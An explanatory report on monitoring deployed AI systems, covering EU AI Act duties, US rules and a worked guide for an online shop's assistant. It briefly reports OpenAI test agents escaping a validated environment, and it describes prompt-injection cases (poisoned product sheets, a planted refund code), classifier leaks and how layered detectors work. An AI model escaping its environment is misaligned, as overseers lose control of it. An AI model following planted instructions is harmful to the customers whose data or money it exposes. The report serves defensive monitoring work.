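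Whether anyone has to report the attack depends on the harm. If the hidden text only gets an unqualified applicant an interview, it is probably not a serious incident. The attack could be worse if the vendor retrains the system on its own past rankings, a feedback loop that appliedAI Institute warns can amplify bias. An attacker could plant misleading examples in that data to make the system mark down women. That would probably breach discrimination law, so the employer would have to tell the vendor and the authority immediately, and the vendor would have up to 15 days to report. If the hidden text instead made the system reveal other applicants' details, the employer would probably also have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

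If the vendor had developed the language model itself, its report would go to the European Commission's AI Office, which would pass it on to the national authority.

### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

None of this binds the recruitment vendor yet. The Omnibus (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. For uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. The Omnibus attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities.

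The starting date for Articles 72 and 73 is less clear, because the Omnibus did not postpone the chapter that contains them. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* treats them as applicable since 2 August 2026 for some regulated products. But the rules that define a high-risk system and the requirements a provider must monitor against start on the later dates. Until then a provider has little to evaluate, so the later dates are probably the ones that matter in practice.

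The Omnibus also weakened the plan for a common template. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026. The Commission must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the recruitment rules apply. The stated reason is to give providers more flexibility, but authorities may receive plans that are hard to compare. Guidance on incident reports was also late. It was due by 2 August 2025, but the Commission was still taking comments on a draft that November, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance*.

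Older systems may be exempt from these duties for years. A vendor that lawfully sells the first unit of a product before the rules start can keep selling that product without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. An employer could therefore buy a recruitment system in 2029 that nobody has to monitor under Article 72. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

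### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are the most capable ones. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required their providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against cyberattacks, and track and report serious incidents.

A voluntary code of practice describes the duty to monitor in more detail. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) identifies Measure 3.5 of the code as the counterpart of Article 72. Following the code can help providers show compliance, but according to the Omnibus, codes have limited legal effect.

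The reporting deadlines for general-purpose models resemble those in Article 73, but they also cover serious cybersecurity breaches. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, lists a five-day deadline for these breaches, which include the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. An attack on a high-risk system is reportable only if it causes one of the listed harms. Providers of general-purpose models must also send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

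These reports depend on the provider's own records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) quotes a draft of the code that called for the chain of events behind an incident "as far as it is reconstructable".

### Rules in the United States

The United States has no general federal law like Article 72. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework recommends monitoring after release, but it is voluntary. NIST's 2026 report on this kind of monitoring describes the difficulties involved and imposes no duties.

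Federal agencies do have binding instructions for their own use of AI. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued Memorandum M-25-21, which covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use and monitor them afterwards, including for harm to their performance and security. They had a year to meet these requirements and must stop using systems that don't, although an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers. The duty to monitor would normally apply to an agency that screened applicants with the recruitment system, but not to a private employer using the same product.

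Some state laws cover parts of this gap. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The theft of model weights counts as an incident only if it results in death or injury, a much higher threshold than in the EU's code. California's employment rules require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, eight times the AI Act's minimum for logs, but keeping this data does not amount to monitoring the systems.

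### Do 77.1% of incidents show a lack of monitoring?

*AI Governance Doesn’t End at Deployment*, a post on a software company's forum, reports that 77.1% of analysed AI incidents "lacked evidence of EU AI Act post-market monitoring". The figure suggests that companies already fall far short of Article 72, and the post treats it as a sign of where the real governance gap lies.

The figure comes from *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026). The researchers started with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and kept 480 from 2020 to 2026. They then used a program to search the reports for words associated with monitoring and combine the results with information about who had detected each incident. They say this method doesn't replace a legal assessment.

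All the incidents happened before Article 72 could have applied. The 77.1% appears to be a share of the whole worldwide sample, but Article 72 covers only high-risk systems on the EU market. The researchers excluded malicious misuse, so the figure is very weak evidence about attacks.

A reporter covering a biased algorithm also has no particular reason to describe the company's monitoring. If a share m of organisations monitored their systems, and a share r of the reports about those organisations mentioned it, evidence of monitoring would appear in a share m × r of all incidents. In the study it appeared in 9.4%. If half the reports on organisations that monitored mentioned it, about 19% of organisations monitored their systems. If only a tenth did, 94% of organisations monitored them. Since r is unknown, the study's result is consistent with both near-universal monitoring and widespread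 neglect.

Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that missing documentation may reflect a governance failure or only incomplete reporting. They also point out that the database probably misses problems that companies found and fixed themselves. Yet in several places the paper describes the 77.1% as non-compliance.

In their most striking comparison, 87.5% of the 24 incidents that organisations detected internally counted as at least partly compliant with Article 72, against 5.3% of the other 456. Another weakness is that the compliance score depended partly on how an incident was detected, so the method itself would produce much of this gap.

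Other research supports caution about the database. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that such databases rely on media coverage and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues compared the AI Incident Database with the reports that California requires from operators of self-driving cars. They used each source to judge which of six phases the incidents had reached. Agreement between the two sets of judgments was 0.062, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

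The 77.1% figure does show that outsiders can rarely tell whether anyone was monitoring a system that failed. The AI Act may not change that, because providers must show their monitoring plans to the authorities but need not publish them. A similar study in 2029 could find just as little evidence of monitoring even if every provider complied.

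## How to build monitoring in production, and what it costs

The AI Act would probably not require the online shop to monitor its assistant, so the shop has to decide what monitoring is worth paying for. Suppose the assistant handles 5,000 conversations a day, looks up orders, searches suppliers' product sheets and has recently become able to issue refunds. The shop already has uptime alerts, a few hundred test questions and two logs whose entries nobody can match to each other.

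The shop is unlikely to find one product that does everything. In their review, Naveed and colleagues found no source that covered an entire production system, from the incoming data to the business process that uses the output. Existing approaches mostly automate observation and alerts, while people still do much of the setup, investigation and response. The shop will have to combine several parts, and staff time will probably cost it more than software.

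### List the models, agents and credentials

The shop starts by listing everything that can act on its behalf. For each agent, it records the model and version, the tools and credentials the agent uses, the data it reads and the person who can switch it off. The list should also cover old tokens and test accounts. Cline left a token active because it deleted the wrong one, and a note of what each token was for would have made that mistake less likely.

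McDaniel (2026), in *AI Agent Threat Response*, also recommends an inventory of agents and a search for exposed credentials. He works for GitGuardian, which sells credential protection. The company found more than ten credentials on 44% of the machines compromised in one wave of the Shai-Hulud attacks, which steal secrets from developers. Compromised machines are not a fair sample of developers' laptops, but an agent running on a laptop with that many credentials may be able to use all of them, including those its owner has forgotten.

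### Record traces in a common format

OpenTelemetry, an open project for monitoring software, publishes shared names for the data in a trace. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* treats each model call, document search or tool call as a span, which is one timed step of a trace. If the shop uses these names, it should be able to change model providers without rewriting all its alerts. But the default settings leave out much of what an investigator would need.

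| Information | Recorded by default? | Use to the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Model requested and model that answered | Yes | Noticing an unannounced change of model |
| Token counts | Yes | Noticing stolen access or an agent stuck in a loop |
| Tool name | Yes | Knowing that a lookup or refund took place |
| Tool arguments and results | No | Knowing whose order it was |
| Identifiers of retrieved documents | No | Finding conversations that used a poisoned product sheet |
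| Instructions, prompts and answers | No | Reading what the customer and the model wrote |
| Version and trust level of each document | No, the shop must add them | Connecting an action to outside text |

Suppose the assistant reveals the neighbour's address while these defaults are in place. The trace would show a successful call to the lookup tool at 14:05 but not the order number, so the rule that compares the signed-in customer with the order's owner would not work.

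OpenTelemetry suggests putting the full text in traces where volume is manageable and privacy rules allow it, for example before production. For production, it recommends storing the text separately, with its own access controls, and putting only a reference in the trace. A team could easily record everything in development, stop recording the text at launch for privacy reasons, and never build the separate store. It would then lack its best evidence when real attackers arrive.

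The chat platform and the order database also need a shared identifier for each request. *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026) names the standard for this, W3C Trace Context, which passes the identifier from one service to the next in a header called traceparent. Each service can then copy the identifier into its own log. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system that doesn't yet pass such an identifier between agents. Its five traced agents write separate logs, which staff must join to follow one request.

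The shop may face the same problem if it uses several agents to handle each refund. *Agent System Operations* (2026) gives an example in which one agent applies the refund policy, another calls the refund tool and a third verifies the result. The trace records what each agent passes to the next. If a customer receives €500 instead of €50, staff can see whether the policy agent chose the wrong amount or the tool agent changed it.

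Even a complete trace may not explain a failure. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) points out that an outdated memory entry used at step 3 can cause a failure at step 18, and that OpenTelemetry's spans don't record how fresh a memory is. The team should therefore add each memory entry's date and origin to the trace.

The conventions' field names may also still change, because both the page on model calls and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* have the status "Development". If two of the shop's services used different versions, an alert that looks for one version's field name would silently miss events from the other service. A daily test alert, like the one for Sysdig's detection rule, would reveal the problem.

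### Turn release tests into live checks

The shop can't run its release tests unchanged on live conversations, because nobody has written the right answer to a real customer's question in advance. But many of the tests can become rules that compare an answer with its trace. A test that expects "Thursday" for an invented order becomes a check that any delivery date in an answer matches the date from the order tool. A test of the refund policy becomes a check that every refund has a recorded return and doesn't exceed the price paid.

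Helpfulness is harder to check by rule, so a second model can score a random sample of conversations. As with release tests, a sample of 299 a day, about 6% of the shop's traffic, would very probably include at least one conversation with a fault that affects 1% of them. The scoring model must still recognise the fault. Naveed and colleagues advise scoring the document search separately from the answer, because a bad answer may come from the wrong document or from a misreading of the right one.

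The shop can also put the original test questions to the live assistant every night, using a test customer with invented orders, and compare the results with those at launch. This can reveal a fault introduced by the model provider even if the shop hasn't changed its own code. If a drift measure shows that customers have started asking about new topics, someone needs to write test questions about those.

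### Checks that block and reviews that follow

A check that runs before an action can prevent harm, but it makes the customer wait and sometimes blocks a legitimate request. A review afterwards doesn't delay the customer, but the harm may already have happened. The delays below are rough estimates for the shop, except for the 30 minutes, which is the limit OpenAI gave for reviewing its coding agents' sessions.

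| Control | Runs | Delay for the customer | Delay before the shop can react |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup tool checks who owns the order | Before the lookup | A few milliseconds | None |
| Employee approves a large refund | Before the refund | Minutes to hours | None |
| Classifier reads the answer | While the model writes | Usually well under a second | A few words may escape |
| Rules run on the finished trace | After the conversation | None | Seconds to minutes |
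| Model reviews the whole session | After the conversation | None | Up to 30 minutes |
| Employee reads a random sample | The next day | None | About a day |

Irreversible harm needs a blocking check, so the ownership check belongs in the lookup tool. The shop can leave rude answers to the next day's sample. Refunds fall in between, because the shop may be able to recover the money from a customer but probably not from a fraudster who has closed the account. The shop could pay small refunds at once and have an employee approve the rest.

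A blocking check can also let through text that it has flagged. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a classifier that scores an answer as the model writes it and stops the answer if the score gets too high. During testing, a bug in the surrounding software let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the content, easily enough for a name and address. The shop should therefore test both whether the classifier raises a flag and whether the text then stops.

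Organisations differ in how much they check AI actions beforehand. In a 2026 poll by the professional association ISACA, 36% of respondents said people approve most AI-generated actions before they happen, 26% said people review selected decisions afterwards, and 11% said people intervene only after an alert. Another 20% didn't know.

### How many alerts are false

Attacks are usually rare among ordinary requests, so most alerts from even a good detector are false. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 10 are attacks. Its detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary requests. On an average day, it raises 9.5 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones.

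If s is the share of attacks that a detector catches, f its false positive rate and π the share of requests that are attacks, the share of alerts that are genuine is

sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π))

In this example, 0.94% of alerts, or roughly one in 106, would be correct. Reading them all at five minutes each would take 84 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than ten people. The reviewers would spend nearly all that time on innocent customers and would probably become careless.

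A second check on the flagged requests reduces the work. Suppose it keeps 90% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones.

| | True alerts | False alerts | Genuine share | Attacks missed | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 9.5 | About 1,000 | 0.9% | 0.5 | 84 hours |
| Detector and second check | About 8.6 | About 10 | 46% | About 1.4 | 1.5 hours |

One person can now read every alert in a morning, but the service misses about 10 attacks a week instead of 3 or 4.

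The calculation assumes that the second check's errors are independent of the detector's, so that it still rejects 99% of harmless requests odd enough to have fooled the detector. That may be far too optimistic if both checks learned from the same examples. If 20% of the false alerts got through instead of 1%, about 200 would remain, and only 4% of the remaining alerts would be genuine.

Using detectors that work by different methods may help. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared detectors on attempts to get past a model's safeguards. The scores of two separate classifiers agreed more closely than those of a separate classifier and a detector that read the model's internal activity. The comparison covered only attacks, so it doesn't show whether the false alarms would be independent too.

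The averages also assume that each attack has an independent chance of being caught. But a fraudster who finds a wording that passes both checks can reuse it, and the detection rate for that wording is zero.

The online shop is 200 times smaller, so at the same attack rate it would see one attack about every 20 days. The detector alone would raise five false alerts a day, which an employee could read in 25 minutes. A second check would save very little work and would throw away a tenth of the true alerts, so the shop is better off without it. The greater risk is that the reviewer will get bored, since they would see about a hundred false alerts for every real one.

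### What layered detectors cost to run

The best public figures on how much computing and how many refusals monitoring adds come from Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which try to block requests for help with chemical, biological and other weapons. The researchers write a "constitution", a list of allowed and forbidden topics, and have a model generate training examples from it. The first production version, described by Sharma and colleagues, used separate classifiers for the user's input and the model's answer. It increased computing by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which would mean 3,800 extra refusals a day at a million daily requests.

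The 2026 version screens all traffic with a much cheaper detector called a linear probe. While a model writes, it produces long lists of internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up:

p = σ(w · x + b)

In this formula, x is the list of activations at one token, w and b are the learned values, and σ turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. The system averages the result over neighbouring tokens so one odd word doesn't stop an answer. For an example model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many.

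When the probe's score is high, a separate classifier reads both the request and the answer, and the system combines the two scores. The researchers ran it in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The probe's many false alarms are acceptable because each one takes a little computing instead of a person's time.

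| | First version (2025) | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Refusals on real traffic | 0.38 percentage points more | 0.05% of requests |

The 1% comes from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* and applies to traffic for Claude Opus 4.0, a large model. The same classifier would add a larger percentage to the cost of running a small, cheap model. The post's 87% drop in refusals holds only against the original system. Refusals fell by about a third compared with Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design, which had a refusal rate of 0.073%. A version with two classifiers and no probe had an even lower rate, 0.036%, but cost about eight times as much to run.

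The cheaper system doesn't seem to be weaker. Testers made 198,000 attempts to defeat it over about 1,700 hours and found one serious vulnerability, the lowest rate of any version. But all the testers were seeking help with weapons, so the result is little evidence of how well the system handles refund fraud.

The shop can't copy the probe because it rents its model and has no access to the activations. It could pay for a separate classifier, or it could rely on its provider's safeguards against dangerous content and write its own rules for orders and refunds. The second option is cheaper and probably better, since a provider can't know which customer may see which order.

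### What it costs to store traces

OpenTelemetry lists high storage costs among the reasons not to record full text by default. For an assistant as small as the shop's, storage costs almost nothing. Its 10 million tokens a day take up about 40 megabytes at four bytes per token, or about 7 gigabytes over six months. At an assumed price of $0.03 per gigabyte per month, storing that much text would cost about 20 cents a month. Even if extra fields and a search service raised that a hundredfold, the shop would pay about $22 a month.

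Agents that work for hours are another matter, because each model call usually includes everything that came before it. If every step adds s tokens and the trace stores the full input each time, n steps take up

s(1 + 2 + … + n) = s × n(n + 1)/2

A coding session with 200 steps of 500 tokens each would take about 10 million tokens to store if the record of each step repeated all the earlier messages. That is as much as the shop's assistant uses in a day. Storing each message once and referring to it afterwards would reduce the total to 100,000.

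Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that logging every step of every agent would be impractically expensive for a bank, though they give no figures. They recommend recording more for risky agents than for harmless ones, such as one that summarises meeting notes. They also cite NetFlow, a network protocol with which companies may record only one data packet in a thousand.

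Sampling works well for measuring quality but badly for finding attacks. If 10 of a day's million requests are attacks, a sample of one in a thousand would include an attack about once every 100 days. The shop should therefore keep the short fields, such as the customer, tool and order, for every conversation. If it has to save money, it can sample the full text.

### Who can read the logs, and for how long

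Logs of complete conversations are an attractive target for thieves. Customers type in addresses, card numbers and sometimes passwords, and anyone who copied the logs would get all of it without having to trick the assistant. Srikumar and Nguyen want a shared trace format to specify from the start what gets logged, who can access it and how long it is kept.

The simplest protection is to remove card numbers and passwords before anything reaches the log. OpenTelemetry lets developers add a step that edits the text before it is stored. But too much redaction destroys evidence. If that step removes every web address as personal data, nobody will be able to see where a malicious link led.

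The shop can instead replace each customer number with a code calculated from the number and a secret key, so the same customer always gets the same code. The rule that compares a customer with an order's owner still works on the codes, and a thief without the key can't easily recover the customer numbers.

*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes traces that can hold a short preview of a prompt or its hash, a fingerprint calculated from the text. Identical prompts have the same hash, so the shop could count repeated attacks without storing the prompts themselves. But changing one letter produces a completely different hash, so counting matching hashes would have been nearly useless against the copying campaign that sent Claude many variations of one prompt.

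Access to the logs should depend on the job. An engineer who investigates slow replies needs times and error codes. Only the few people who investigate incidents need the logged text, and the shop should record each time they open it. The assistant's own account should be able to add entries but not read or delete them, so that someone who takes over the assistant can't also steal the archive or erase evidence of the attack. If a model reviews the logs, it will read text written by attackers and may follow instructions hidden there, so its only tool should be one for raising an alert.

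The retention period for logs must balance privacy against the time an attack can stay hidden. Thirty days would have been too short for EchoLeak, which took Microsoft about four months to fix. If data protection law allows it, the shop might keep full text for 90 days and the short fields for a year, and preserve everything relevant once an investigation starts. If someone discovers a poisoned product sheet after five months, staff can still list the affected conversations and refunds, but they can no longer read what customers wrote.

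### Name an owner and rehearse the shutdown

Someone must have the authority to act on an alert as soon as it arrives. When ISACA asked who would ultimately be responsible if an AI system caused harm, 28% of respondents named the board or executives and 20% didn't know. A board can accept blame afterwards, but it won't respond to an alert overnight. The shop needs a named employee who may suspend the assistant without asking first, and a deputy for when that person is away.

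Having someone on duty at all hours takes 168 hours a week, more than four full-time employees can cover. A small shop can't afford that for one assistant. It could instead automate a few reliable rules at night, such as suspending all refunds after three without a recorded return.

Few organisations have practised switching an AI system off. In ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy*, 12% of respondents had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly. Another 39% didn't know whether they had a documented process. When asked how long a halt would take, 56% didn't know, 32% thought they could do it within an hour and 7% said it would take longer. In Europe, ISACA found that 59% didn't know and 21% expected to manage it within half an hour.

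These answers come from individuals, and some of those who don't know may have a colleague who does. The confident answers also deserve some doubt, because only 12% report a regularly tested process, so most of the 32% must be estimating without regular tests to support their answer.

Switching the assistant off entirely would be expensive for the shop. If an employee needs six minutes to answer a customer, handling 5,000 conversations a day would take 500 hours, or more than 60 people. A manager may therefore hesitate while an attack continues, so the shop should prepare to shut the assistant down in stages, suspending refunds first, then order lookups, and replacing the assistant with a contact form last.

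A rehearsal can take place on a quiet morning. One employee raises a test alert without warning, and another measures the time until the assistant's last tool call. They then try the cancelled credentials, which should fail, and check that the traces survived. ISACA also recommends agreeing on escalation paths and fallback options in advance. For the shop, this could mean knowing whom to call at the model provider and having the contact form ready.

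### Turn incidents into tests

After an incident, the shop should test the next release against the same attack. Suppose a customer has used the code BLUE40 from a poisoned product sheet to get a refund. Staff replace the real names in the trace with invented ones and save it as a release test. They then write variations with another code, in another language, or with the instruction hidden in a product review. If a later update undoes the fix, these tests should fail before the update reaches customers.

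The incident should also lead to a live rule, preferably one about the harm (a refund without a return) instead of the wording (BLUE40).

The shop can also use past incidents to estimate how much its monitoring misses. Every day it can use a test account to send the live assistant two harmless imitations of known attacks, then record whether an alert appears and how long someone takes to respond. If staff notice 57 of 60 in a month, the detection rate is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 86% to 99%. The response times directly measure detection delay. Real attackers may use methods that nobody has thought to imitate, so the detection rate for real attacks is probably lower.

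### Are narrow permissions better than detection?

McDaniel argues that limiting what an agent can reach matters more than detecting what it does. An agent that uses a valid credential can look completely normal, and the danger may be visible only in the sequence of its actions. For example, a coding agent may routinely read files and send web requests. If it reads a file of passwords and then sends them out in a web request, a detector may recognise the theft only after the passwords are gone. Denying the agent access to the file would have prevented the theft.

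His employer sells the kind of control he recommends, but the argument is sound. Permissions also cost less than monitoring. A programmer can restrict the lookup tool to the signed-in customer's orders in perhaps an afternoon, and the restriction then applies to every conversation without anyone reading an alert.

Srikumar and Nguyen reply that constraints alone work only if someone can predict the failures, and that monitoring is for failures nobody predicted. OpenAI's test agents escaped from an environment the company had validated, which supports their argument.

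Permissions also don't prevent misuse that stays within them. Suppose the shop lets the assistant pay refunds of up to €50 without approval. A fraudster with 200 accounts could claim €50 on each and take €10,000 without exceeding the limit. Only a comparison across accounts would reveal the fraud. Permissions don't prevent biased or wrong advice either, because the assistant needs no special access to give it.

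Detection may come too late, as it would have with EchoLeak, and it can't find events that nobody recorded. Alerts also do little unless someone responds to them. A company that can't afford both detection and permission limits should therefore limit permissions first.

Narrow permissions make detection easier. Once the lookup tool refuses to fetch other people's orders, each refusal is a useful signal. Customers do mistype order numbers, but typing errors probably don't explain 30 refusals on one account in an hour. McDaniel also recommends honeytokens, which are fake credentials that trigger an alert when someone tries to use them. Because they have no legitimate use, they should cause very few false alarms. The shop could put one among the assistant's settings almost for free.

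However, permissions tend to grow. Srikumar and Nguyen report that between November 2024 and February 2026, "action" tools, which can edit files, run code or make payments, rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use. The shop's assistant began by looking up parcels and can now pay out money. Each time it gains a tool, the owner should update the inventory, set a limit for the new tool and check that the trace records its arguments.
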